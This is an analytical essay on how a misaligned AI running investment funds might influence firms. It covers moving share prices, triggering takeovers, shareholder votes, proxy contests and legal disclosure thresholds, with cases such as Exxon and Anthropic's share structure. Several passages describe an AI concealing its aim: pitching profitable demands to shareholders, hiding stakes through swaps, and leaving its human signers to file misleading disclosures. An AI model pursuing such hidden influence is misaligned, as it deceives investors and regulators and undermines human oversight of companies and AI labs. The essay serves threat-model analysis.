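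The two-thirds figure refers to the market's sensitivity to prices, not to the share of the AI fund's purchase that competitors cancel. In the study, "passive" investors are those who ignore prices, including index funds and anyone else with a fixed portfolio. An AI that held certain firms for its own purposes, whatever their price, would count as passive. Suppose that such AIs replaced a tenth of the investors who do respond to prices. If nobody else reacted, the elasticity of demand would fall by 10 percent, from 0.4 to 0.36, and the price multiplier would rise from 2.5 to about 2.8. With the response that Haddad and colleagues estimate, the elasticity would fall by only about 3 percent and the multiplier would rise to about 2.6. So competition would keep these AIs from making prices much easier to move, although prices are already fairly easy to move.

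Haddad and colleagues list several reasons why investors do not respond more: learning which shares are mispriced costs money, mandates restrict how managers may react, and managers may have goals other than the best return for the risk they take. Capable AI analysts could make it cheaper to find mispriced shares. Rival funds would then correct the effect of an AI's purchases on prices more quickly, though mandates would still restrict them.

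### Comparing the answers

The formula and the example of the 2 percent purchase involve about the same number of shares, because investors with 2 percent of all wealth start out with about 2 percent of each dirty firm and sell it all. Yet the formula gives a change in the cost of capital of 0.44 basis points, while a multiplier of 1 gives 8. The two calculations differ in how far the price has to move before other investors will trade with them. With a dividend yield of 4 percent, 0.44 basis points corresponds to a price change of only about 0.11 percent, so the formula in effect assumes a price multiplier of about 0.055. A multiplier of 1 is about eighteen times as large, and so is the resulting change in the cost of capital.

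| Price multiplier | Price change when 2 percent of the firm changes hands | Change in the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.055 (implied by the formula) | 0.11 percent | 0.44 basis points |
| 1 (the example) | 2 percent | 8 basis points |
| 2.5 (Huebner's estimate) | 5 percent | 19 basis points |

For a single firm, the theory predicts an even smaller effect, because one firm is a tiny part of anyone's portfolio. A firm worth $100 billion makes up 0.2 percent of a $50 trillion market. Suppose its shares are twice as volatile as the market and have a correlation of 0.5 with other shares. The full version of the formula, which also allows for differences in volatility, gives an effect of about 0.07 basis points.

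The estimates from actual holdings are probably the better guide to the months after a purchase, because they include investors whose mandates stop them from reacting. It is less clear whether they are the better guide over several years, because they compare prices and holdings quarter by quarter and do not follow one large purchase for as long as a factory takes to pay for itself. In that time, new investors can enter and clients can move money to managers who are free to sell. The assumption that the price stays at $102 is therefore more doubtful than the assumption that it gets there.

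Even the largest figure in the table would change few investment decisions. To lower the firm's cost of capital by one percentage point, the fund would have to raise the share price by a third, so that the $4 dividend was 3 percent of it. That means buying about a third of the firm if the multiplier is 1, or about 13 percent if it is 2.5, though estimates from ordinary trades may not hold for purchases this large. A shareholder with a third of the votes could pressure managers directly and would have little need to influence them through the share price. The fund's clients would also pay well above $100 for each share.

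### Whether managers respond to the share price

A higher share price affects what a firm does only if it changes what managers can do, want to do or believe. A firm about to sell new shares benefits directly. To raise $1 billion at $100 a share, it has to issue 10 million shares, but at $102 it needs only about 9.8 million. The existing owners therefore keep roughly $20 million more of the firm. A firm that pays for its factories out of profits doesn't get this benefit.

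In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler ranked US firms by how much they appeared to depend on selling shares to fund new projects, using measures such as cash, debt and profits. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth. An AI that tried to influence firms by moving their share prices would therefore have more effect on a biotech company with no sales than on a profitable car maker. Such studies are hard to interpret because share prices also rise when a firm's prospects improve, which is itself a good reason to invest more.

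*The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, a 2012 review by Philip Bond, Alex Edmans and Itay Goldstein, describes two ways share prices affect firms that do not need to raise money. Managers may have a personal stake in the price, and they may learn from it.

Share-based pay gives executives a stake in the share price. A chief executive with $50 million in the company's shares gains $1 million when the price rises by 2 percent. A buyer who pushes up the price can influence the executive this way only if the executive knows what caused the rise. A single company's share price often moves by nearly 2 percent in a day, and the price doesn't show who bought the shares or why.

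This is a general problem with trying to influence firms through share prices. If the AI fund bought the firm's shares because the firm lets AI agents act without human approval, the managers might well attribute the higher price to last quarter's sales and change nothing. To influence them, the fund would have to publish its rule for buying and selling, as index providers publish their standards for entry, or trade so consistently that managers worked out the rule themselves. Publishing the rule would also show the fund's clients what it was doing.

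An AI could avoid this problem by supplying cheap capital to firms that already do what it wants and letting them outgrow the others. *Tilting the Wrong Firms*, a 2026 paper on socially responsible investing, describes the same strategy among investors who move money toward sustainable firms to help them grow faster, and cites Berk and van Binsbergen's work as a reason to doubt the strategy. The firms' managers would not need to know that the AI existed, but the change in the cost of capital would still have to be large enough to affect which factories they build.

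Managers also learn from prices because a price combines the opinions of many investors, some of whom know things that managers do not. If a company announces an expensive new product and its shares fall sharply, the managers may reconsider. A fund that bought heavily after the announcement could make the product look more promising than other investors believed.

Other investors might be slow to correct the mistake. In *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang model a trader who knows that a project is bad. Normally the trader would profit by selling before others found out. But if the selling leads managers to cancel the project, the firm becomes worth more and the trader earns less. Traders therefore hold back, and the share price reflects bad news more slowly than good news. An AI that supported a bad project by buying shares would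 benefit from this reluctance. However, the model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often managers cancel projects because of the share price.

### Whether low prices invite takeovers

Selling could have a more drastic effect than buying. If it pushes down a firm's share price, another company can buy the firm cheaply, replace the managers and change everything the firm does. Managers who fear this have a reason to keep the share price up even if they own no shares and the firm needs no new money.

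The effect of a low share price on the chance of a takeover is hard to measure, because the price also rises when investors expect a takeover. A firm that is about to become a target can therefore look expensive even if a low price first attracted the buyer. *The real effects of financial markets* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) tries to separate the two effects by studying mutual funds whose clients withdrew money. Such a fund has to sell shares whatever it thinks of the companies, so a price fall caused by its sales should not reflect any new information about them.

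With this method, they found that a fall in valuation from the 75th percentile of firms to the 25th raised the likelihood of a takeover by 7 percentage points. That effect is large, since the average likelihood was 6 percent, but it requires a large fall in valuation. A fund that sold 2 percent of a firm would lower the share price by perhaps only 5 percent, even with a multiplier of 2.5.

Malcolm Wardlaw showed in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns* (2020) that earlier studies measured forced sales in a flawed way. The measure values the shares that funds are likely to sell at the previous quarter's price, then divides by the value of all trading in the share during the current quarter. Suppose funds have to sell 1 million shares, which were worth $100 each last quarter, and 10 million shares are traded this quarter. If the price stays at $100, the measure is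 10 percent. If the price falls to $80 for an unrelated reason, such as a failed product, the value of all trading falls from $1 billion to $800 million, and the measure rises to 12.5 percent. Forced sales then seem to have increased and caused the fall in price, even though the funds sold the same number of shares.

When Wardlaw removed the current quarter's price change from the measure, much of the apparent effect of forced sales on prices disappeared. The 7-point estimate may therefore partly reflect firms that became cheap because something had gone wrong. It is still plausible that cheap firms attract buyers, but the study is now weaker evidence that a fund could cause a takeover by selling shares.

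Even if an AI could trigger a takeover by selling its shares in a firm, it would have little control over what happened next. The buyer might be a rival that wanted the firm's factories and had no interest in the AI's aims. The takeover could remove managers who stood in the AI's way, but the AI would not choose their replacements.

### What trades by AI funds do to prices

*AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* (Huang and You, 2025) studied how AI funds affect prices and investment when, as far as anyone knows, the funds aim only for good returns. It covered 2,415 actively managed US equity mutual funds from 2010 to 2023. A fund counted as an AI fund if its prospectus said it used AI to invest, it had applied for AI patents, or its managers had expertise in AI. By this definition, there were 333 AI funds at the end of 2023, with about $3.6 trillion, or roughly 13 percent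 of the industry's assets. Counts that rely only on funds' own statements about using AI give a much smaller total. The broader definition includes funds in which a person with a background in AI picks every share, so the $3.6 trillion does not measure how much money AI controls.

In the study, after funds adopted AI, their trades became better at predicting companies' earnings over the next one to five quarters, but worse at predicting earnings nine to twelve quarters ahead. Where AI funds owned more of a company, its share price also contained more information about near-term earnings and less about earnings two to three years away, although the evidence for the longer-term decline was statistically weaker.

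Investment also followed the share price less closely in companies where AI funds held more shares. Normally a firm invests more when its market value is high compared with the value of its assets in its accounts. This link was weaker in these companies for both research spending and spending on buildings and equipment. Huang and You's explanation is that managers relied less on the price because it had become a poorer guide to the long-term value of projects. They point out that this need not lead to worse decisions, because managers can use other information.

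It is less certain that AI caused these changes. To test this, Huang and You used two factors that made a fund more likely to adopt AI: whether its managers in 2010 had attended universities strong in AI research, and how close its offices were to an AI hub. The results held up, but a fund near an AI hub may also differ in other ways, such as holding more shares in young technology companies. The study's explanation also depends on AI being worse at long-term forecasts than at short-term ones. That may have been true of the systems funds used up to 2023, but Huang and You accept that better AI could overcome this weakness.

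If the findings hold, they are a small-scale example of drift. An AI would also find it harder to steer a firm on purpose, because moving the share price has less influence on managers who no longer trust it as a guide.

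## How much influence do shareholder votes bring?

A fund that moves a share price influences managers only if they notice and draw the conclusion it wants. Votes influence managers more directly, because shareholders elect the board that can fire the chief executive. Voting also costs an AI less than trading does. Buying worse investments to serve its own aim reduces its clients' returns, but it can vote the shares it already holds however it likes without changing its investments. If the vote lowers the firm's value by $1 billion, a fund with 5 percent of the shares loses $50 million and the other shareholders bear the rest.

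### What shareholders can and cannot decide

US shareholders usually elect directors once a year. They also vote on mergers and charter changes, and cast advisory votes on executive pay. Most don't attend the shareholder meeting and instead send voting instructions, called proxies. An investor who wants different directors can nominate candidates and ask other shareholders to vote for them, which is called a proxy contest.

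Shareholders cannot vote to close a factory or drop a product. State law leaves such decisions to the board, and every director, even one nominated by a single investor, owes duties to the company and all its shareholders. Suppose the imaginary $100 billion fund wants the $100 billion firm to let AI agents act without human approval. The fund generally cannot put a binding order to a vote, so it has to elect directors who favour the change or persuade the current ones.

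The fund could also submit a shareholder proposal. A federal rule, Rule 14a-8, lets qualifying shareholders place proposals in the materials that a company sends out before its shareholder meeting. Companies can leave a proposal out on any of 13 grounds, according to Gensler (2022), in *Statement On Proposed Amendments To Rule 14a-8*. One ground is that the proposal concerns ordinary business, which might well cover the use of AI agents. Even when proposals pass, most are only recommendations.

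Even this tool may disappear. In September 2026 the SEC, the US markets regulator, proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8 and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). Where those gave no right to include a proposal in the company's materials, an investor would generally have to prepare and send out its own to win votes, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. That would be a bigger obstacle for a small campaign group than for a fund with $100 billion.

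Much of what shareholders achieve comes through engagement, private talks in which a shareholder presses managers for changes. Managers have reason to listen because an unhappy shareholder may later vote against directors or support rival candidates.

### What activist hedge funds achieve with small stakes

Activist hedge funds buy a stake in a company to change it. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) covers 1,059 cases from 2001 to 2006, involving 236 funds and 882 US companies. Most of the cases come from the forms that investors must file when they own more than 5 percent of a company and want to influence it. Cases with smaller stakes come from news reports.

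The median fund owned 6.3 percent of the company when it first filed and 9.1 percent at its peak. Even the stake at the 95th percentile, 31.5 percent, was well short of a majority. In about half of the cases, the fund said publicly only that it wanted to talk to the company about raising its value. In the 548 cases with a specific goal, the funds achieved it 40.6 percent of the time and part of it another 25.8 percent.

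One success involved almost no conflict. In November 2003 MLF Investments disclosed that it owned 5.8 percent of Alloy, a marketing and retail company, and suggested that Alloy split off its merchandise business. Alloy gave the fund's founder a board seat about a year later and announced the split in May 2005. Pirate Capital was more confrontational with James River Coal. It bought 7.9 percent of the company, wrote to the board that the senior managers were "simply not up to the task", and demanded that the company consider selling itself. Pirate Capital had three board seats a little over nine months after its first filing.

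The size of the stake was only weakly correlated with success (0.10), though this is hard to interpret because funds may buy more where they expect resistance. Most of the companies were also fairly small, because a meaningful stake in a large one costs so much. The median fund invested less than $16 million at its peak, in 2006 dollars.

Other shareholders usually had a reason to support these hedge funds. In the weeks around the announcement of a campaign, share prices rose about 7 percent more than market movements explained, and they did not fall back over the next year. The largest gains came when the fund wanted the company sold. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, sided with the hedge fund in 23 of the 32 cases where the press reported its advice. Earlier studies reviewed by Brav and colleagues found that pension funds and mutual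 funds had achieved little as activists, even though many were much bigger than the hedge funds.

The success rate comes from funds that mostly asked for things shareholders like, such as higher dividends or a sale at a good price, and that chose companies where they thought they could win. A fund with an unpopular demand would probably do worse.

Activism could still contribute to drift. *Common Ownership and Hedge Fund Activism* models large investors who own shares in most companies and promote rules that make managers answer to shareholders. Those rules help activist hedge funds, and managers who fear activists invest less. Lower investment across the economy reduces wages and moves wealth from workers to shareholders, possibly without any investor intending it. This result is theoretical, and in the same model activism usually benefits society when investors own shares in fewer companies.

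### How a 0.02 percent holder won three seats at Exxon

In 2021, a new investment firm called Engine No. 1 challenged ExxonMobil's board while owning about 0.02 percent of the company. Its shares were worth $50 million, and the whole company was worth nearly $250 billion, according to Hart Energy. The firm argued that Exxon was unprepared for a shift away from fossil fuels and was putting shareholders' money at risk, and it nominated four directors with experience in the energy industry. After a six-month proxy contest, three of them won seats on the 12-member board, Energy Voice reported.

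Almost all the votes came from other investors. BlackRock, the second-largest shareholder with 6.6 percent, voted for three of the nominees (Bloomberg, *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*). Vanguard voted for two. Together, the two index fund managers owned about 14 percent of Exxon (ThinkAdvisor, *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote*, 2021), about 700 times as much as Engine No. 1. Their support was especially valuable because private investors, who usually side with management, held around 40 percent of the shares (Skadden, *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean*, 2021).

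Engine No. 1 drew on discontent that already existed among Exxon's shareholders. Exxon's returns had trailed those of its competitors for years. BlackRock and Vanguard had backed a proposal on climate risk in 2017, and in 2020 BlackRock and other large shareholders voted against some of the company's board candidates, according to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021). At a company with satisfied shareholders, an activist would first have to persuade them that something was wrong.

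The three seats did not give Engine No. 1 control of Exxon either. The other nine directors could outvote its nominees. In 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, which would be a surprising purchase for a company preparing to move away from oil.

### How index funds changed company boards

In 2017 BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, often called the Big Three, also began campaigns of their own to press companies to appoint more women as directors. BlackRock and State Street adopted policies of voting against re-electing directors at companies that made too little progress, according to a summary of the research on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

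*The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity* (Gormley, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares companies where the Big Three owned more shares with companies where they owned fewer, before and after the campaigns began. If public opinion pushed all companies equally toward appointing women, it would not change the difference between the two groups. The paper estimates that the campaigns led companies to add at least 2.5 times as many women directors in 2019 as in 2016, and that the campaigns account for most of the increase over that period. The method could still overstate the effect if some other pressure fell mainly on the companies where the Big Three owned more shares.

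Among the cases here, this one comes closest to steering the whole market. The Big Three, managing other people's money, changed who sat on boards at many companies within about two years, without having to buy or sell shares. However, appointing a woman to the board is a small change for a company, and the companies found qualified candidates just by looking beyond their managers' usual contacts. A demand to give up a profitable product would have met more resistance, and the study cannot show whether the Big Three would have won.

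### Whether a hidden aim could attract votes

Engine No. 1 and the typical activist hedge fund both won by asking for something that other shareholders wanted. The Big Three needed fewer allies, but their demand was public and many of their clients supported it. An AI with a small stake would therefore have to ask for something that appealed to investors who did not share its aim.

An AI could make a demand that appeals to other shareholders while keeping its aim secret. The imaginary fund could tell them that the firm would save $200 million a year if it stopped paying people to approve what AI agents do. Investors could check the savings and vote for the change without asking why the fund wanted it.

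This works only as long as the AI's aim is also profitable for the firm. If the AI wanted the firm to sell computing power below cost to a company it favoured, the other shareholders would lose money and have a strong reason to refuse. The managers would also look for an ulterior motive, since their jobs might depend on finding one. Exxon spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity in its fight with activists, and companies fought the hedge fund in 41 percent of the cases that Brav and colleagues studied.

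### How large a stake decides a vote

If the fund can't persuade other shareholders, it has only its own votes. Voting-power indices measure how much influence those votes give it. The Banzhaf index considers every combination of yes and no votes the other shareholders could cast, and is the fraction in which the fund's votes decide the outcome. It counts each combination equally, which amounts to assuming that every other shareholder votes by tossing a coin.

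Suppose the fund owns 5 percent of a firm and 1,000 other holders own 0.095 percent each. On average, half of them vote yes, which gives 47.5 percent of all votes. The fund decides the outcome if the others' yes votes fall between 45 and 50 percent, because its 5 percent then makes the difference between a minority and a majority. With 1,000 coin tosses, the standard deviation of the yes votes is

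0.095 × √1,000 / 2 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The fund therefore decides the outcome whenever the result is within 2.5 points (about 1.66 standard deviations) of the average. That happens about 90 percent of the time, so by this measure a 5 percent shareholder nearly controls the firm.

Suppose that a group with 20 percent of the shares always votes together, and the 1,000 small holders own the remaining 75 percent. If the group votes yes, the yes side has about 57.5 percent on average without the fund. The fund can affect the result only if that figure falls below 50 percent, which is more than six standard deviations below the average, so it decides fewer than one vote in a billion. It would need about 20 percent of the shares to decide half of the votes.

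The Shapley–Shubik index, another common measure, gives a different answer even without a group. It is equivalent to assuming that every other holder has the same probability of voting yes, and that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Most votes are then lopsided, and the fund can change the result only when the probability is between about 47 and 53 percent.

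| How the other shareholders vote | Votes that a 5 percent holder decides |
|---|---|
| 1,000 equal holders, each at random | About 90 percent |
| The same, but 10 percent of shares vote as one | About 3 percent |
| The same, but 20 percent of shares vote as one | Fewer than one in a billion |
| All holders share one unknown probability of voting yes | About 5 percent |

Real shareholders often vote alike because they read the same news and often get the same advice from firms like ISS, and many private investors routinely side with management. This makes close votes much rarer than in the first row, which treats votes as coin tosses. But large investors do not all vote the same way. At Exxon, BlackRock and Vanguard disagreed about one of the nominees, and a holder with 5 percent might have decided that seat if the vote was close enough.

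Groups can also form on the side of management. In 2025 Exxon introduced a programme that lets private investors give a standing instruction to vote with the board. The shareholder group As You Sow objected in *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote*. If private investors still held 40 percent of Exxon and the holders of a quarter of those shares joined, 10 percent of all votes would be committed in advance, enough to reduce the 90 percent in the table to 3 percent.

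The indices also leave out persuasion. Engine No. 1 had almost no power at Exxon by any of these measures, yet it won three board seats by persuading other shareholders. The indices are more useful for an AI that cannot tell anyone what it wants. With 5 percent of the shares, that AI would realistically decide an occasional close vote.

### What the law requires at 5, 10 and 30 percent

An investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed US company's voting shares must disclose the stake. The deadline is normally five business days, according to SEC staff guidance (2017, updated several times since). Investors who want to influence control of the company file a long form, Schedule 13D, in which they describe their plans. Passive investors can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, if they certify that they do not hold the shares to influence control.

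The people who sign the form would have to describe the fund's purpose and plans, and a false description could bring legal trouble. But if a misaligned AI had hidden its aim from them too, they might sign a false statement in good faith, and the form would reveal who owned the shares but not what the AI wanted.

A fund could stay below 5 percent and look for allies. Carl Icahn, a well-known activist investor, launched a campaign at Time Warner in 2005 with 2.6 percent of its shares. But investors who agree to coordinate their votes count as one group, which has to file if its members together own more than 5 percent. A fund can also use a swap, a contract that pays it the gains and losses on shares it does not own. The SEC's staff confirmed in July 2026 that an ordinary cash-settled swap does not count toward the 5 percent. That would let an AI hide the size of its financial stake in a company,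 but the swap brings no votes.

US law treats an investor with a 10 percent stake in a company as an insider. A fund with that stake would generally have to report its trades within two business days and hand over to the company any profit from buying and selling the shares within six months. Antitrust law also requires investors to notify the government before large share purchases. Stakes of up to 10 percent are exempt, but only if the investor has "no intention of participating in" the company's basic business decisions. A fund that bought a 5 percent stake for $5 billion to change how a firm uses AI would not qualify.

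In Britain and many other European countries, an investor who reaches about 30 percent of the votes has to offer to buy everyone else's shares. The United States has no general rule of this kind. If the $100 billion firm were British, the imaginary fund could buy a 30 percent stake for $30 billion, but it would then have to offer its remaining $70 billion for the other shares.

### How regulators have restricted large passive holders

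Index fund managers own more than 5 percent of many companies, and they depend on the short form for disclosing these stakes because the long form requires more detail and more frequent updates. In February 2025, the SEC's staff narrowed what investors can do while still using the short form. They may tell a company's managers what they think and how their views could affect their votes. But they may lose the short form if they press for a specific change, for example by hinting that they will vote against directors unless the company changes how it pays executives. *New SEC guidance hits the Big 2, BlackRock and Vanguard* (Kerber, 2025) reported that the restrictions fell mainly on those two firms, which together managed nearly $22 trillion.

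Both firms stopped meeting companies for a time and then resumed, according to the law firm Fenwick. Mondaq's *Striking The Balance* (2025) describes how the pause left some companies without access to their largest shareholders just before close votes. Investors then began to send tightly written agendas before meetings and to add disclaimers about their purpose, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues New CFIs Concerning Schedule 13G Eligibility*. SEC staff clarified in September 2026 that answering a company's questions about past votes, or talking to an activist about how one might vote, does not by itself disqualify an investor from using the short form.

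The SEC also revisited the Exxon contest in October 2026, when it published an investigation of Climate Action 100+, an investor organisation that had flagged climate-related votes to its members. The SEC took no enforcement action but expressed "serious concerns", according to The Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions, “Group” Formation* (2026). In the SEC's view, flagging votes and pressuring members who vote differently can be evidence of an unspoken agreement, which would make the members a group.

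A campaign like the one for women directors would therefore be riskier today, because it relied partly on voting against directors who did not comply. An AI that cast a large index manager's votes would face the same limit. It could still vote as it chose, but if it told companies what they had to do to win its votes, the manager might have to file the long form at every company where it owned more than 5 percent.

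Some of these votes may disappear. In December 2026 the SEC (2026) reminded investment advisers that they and their clients can agree not to vote, to copy how other shareholders vote, or to let the fund's investors decide. If holders of 20 percent of a firm stopped voting, a 5 percent stake would become 6.25 percent of the votes cast. Copying would have the same effect, because copied votes never change which side wins. But a small activist would also lose the large shareholders whose support it needs. Without BlackRock and Vanguard, private investors, who usually support management, would have held almost half of the remaining shares at Exxon.

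### What it would cost to hold a stake in every firm

Listed US companies were worth roughly $70 trillion at the start of 2026, so buying 5 percent of each one would cost about $3.5 trillion. The imaginary fund has about 1/35 of that amount. AI-driven US hedge funds held about $12 billion in 2024, or roughly 1/300 of it.

The purchases would also push up prices. If the fund brought new money into the stock market, Gabaix and Koijen's estimate that each $1 invested adds $5 of market value implies that prices would rise by about 25 percent by the time it finished buying. The fund would pay around 12 percent extra on average, bringing its total cost to $3.9 trillion. Gabaix and Koijen's estimate comes from much smaller flows of money, so the true figure could be quite different.

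The fund would gain more influence by concentrating its money. With $100 billion, it could buy 5 percent of twenty firms worth $100 billion each, which might be enough to matter in a single industry. Mutual funds would find this harder than hedge funds because the law generally makes them spread their money. The fund could instead buy 0.14 percent of every listed company, seven times Engine No. 1's percentage stake in Exxon. But Engine No. 1 spent six months on that one company. According to Brav, Jiang and Kim, activist hedge funds together seek changes at only 200 to 300 US companies a year. AI could make it much cheaper to research a company and write to its shareholders, but each campaign would still need board candidates and a demand that other investors supported.

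An AI could control shareholder votes without buying shares if it decided how an index fund manager voted. The index largely determines which shares the manager owns, but the manager usually chooses how to vote them. An AI that made that choice for BlackRock in 2021 would have controlled 6.6 percent of the votes at Exxon, from a stake worth about $16 billion.

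## Which firms can disregard their shareholders?

An AI that cast all of BlackRock's votes could not outvote a founder who holds most of a company's votes. Exxon had no shareholder with a majority of the votes, which is one reason a firm with 0.02 percent of the shares could win board seats by persuading other shareholders. Companies have several ways to protect their managers from investors, and these work whether or not the investor has good intentions.

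### Unequal votes and founders' majorities

Many founders keep control by holding shares with more votes than those sold to the public. Suppose the founder's shares in the imaginary $100 billion firm carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one. The founder needs only a little over 9 percent of the shares for a majority of the votes. If the imaginary fund bought all the other shares for about $91 billion, it would own most of the firm, but the founder could still outvote it every time, so its score on the Banzhaf index would be zero.

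A founder or family can also own more than half of a company whose shares all carry one vote. This ties up far more money, and their majority shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to others.

Unequal voting rights have become much more common among newly listed companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, the figure was 15 out of 31.

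Large investors have opposed unequal votes for years, but they have little financial reason to avoid companies that have them. Ritter found that shares in technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on them.

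### Staggered boards, poison pills and the courts

On a staggered board, only some of the directors face election each year. If a company has nine directors and elects three a year, a fund that wins every available seat still needs two annual meetings to gain a majority. A fund manager would have to keep its clients' money for that long. Large US companies have mostly moved to electing all directors every year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

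A poison pill makes it very expensive to buy a large stake without the board's consent. It gives every shareholder except the buyer the right to purchase new shares at a discount once the buyer's stake reaches a set limit. Suppose the limit is 15 percent and the imaginary fund reaches it, with 150 million of the firm's one billion shares. The other shareholders may now buy one new share at $50 for each share they own. If they all do, the firm issues 850 million shares and receives $42.5 billion. The firm is then worth $142.5 billion, or about $77 a share. The fund's stake falls from 15 percent to about 8 percent and loses roughly $3.4 billion in value.

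Few large companies keep a poison pill in force when no hostile buyer is threatening them. But a board can usually adopt one within a day, without a shareholder vote, so many more companies could use a pill than have one at any given time.

The fund can still vote its shares if the firm has a poison pill. The fund could hold 14.9 percent of the shares and campaign for new directors who would cancel the pill. If the board is staggered, that campaign would take at least two annual meetings, so the two defences are stronger together.

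Courts also protect directors through the business judgment rule. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that judges do not second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. The rule covers every company incorporated in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies. If the fund sued the firm's directors for spending $200 million a year on people who approve AI agents' actions, it would probably lose, even if the spending was wasteful. But a shareholder who sued the directors for stopping those checks would face the same difficulty.

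### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, combines several of these defences. A misaligned AI might want to influence such a company because its managers decide how much freedom AI systems get.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering of about 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 that day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

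Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the SEC, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
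| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class F consists of a single share. Its voting weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues new Class A shares, so it always carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can control the outcome. They would win even if the other three and every outside shareholder opposed them.

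The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share and uses it to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit, but it can replace a majority of the directors. The general vote fills the other three seats, so the founders decide who gets them.

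Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An investor who complained that the board had given up profits for safety would therefore have a weaker case than at an ordinary company.

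### What buying every public share would obtain

The imaginary fund could have bought all 980 million shares in the offering at the first day's closing price for about $95 billion, nearly all its money. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each co-founder kept roughly 240 million Class A shares, which carry about 1.6 percent of the general votes. At that rate, the fund's shares would carry about 6.5 percent, and the fund would not be able to choose any directors.

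Buying every Class A share would cost roughly $720 billion at the same price and require the founders to sell. If they kept their shares, outsiders could gather at most about 39 percent of the general votes. Even a buyer who held every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent and would be outvoted by the Class F share. Buying out the strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google, would not help, because their Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when an unrelated investor buys them, and the Class A total would stay at 49.9 percent.

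The buyer would get a large claim on Anthropic's profits and a chance of more influence later. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A votes. This could happen if one founder left and the other six were evenly divided. Whoever held most of the Class A votes would then decide the matter.

The Class F share can also expire. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. Class A shareholders would then decide general votes and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also become staggered, and the trust would normally continue to elect the majority. A fund seeking to control Anthropic through its shares might wait decades and then elect only a minority of the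 board.

Elon Musk's SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. The listing concentrated power in Musk, whereas Anthropic's founders share power, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. An AI seeking to influence SpaceX might therefore have to win over only Musk. At Anthropic, it would need four founders for a general vote and at least some of the trust's directors for a board majority.

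### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

OpenAI's board had even stronger formal protection from investors. The business was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors answered to no shareholders. Investors could buy stakes only in for-profit subsidiaries, and Microsoft and others agreed to profit caps of up to one hundred times what they invested. OpenAI's website advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation." Microsoft invested $10 billion in early 2023 but had no right to vote out the nonprofit's directors.

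In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. A former director later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to pursue its mission. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft promised jobs to all of them. Within days the board rehired Altman, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that money explains much of this. OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, and a sale of their shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. During the crisis, outside investors backed away from deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had told an interviewer that losing it would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed."

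The chapter acknowledges that its account is partly speculation. Even if they had owned no equity, employees might have backed Altman out of loyalty or because they distrusted a board that had surprised them. Whatever their motives, the threat worked because OpenAI could not quickly replace its staff or its source of computing power.

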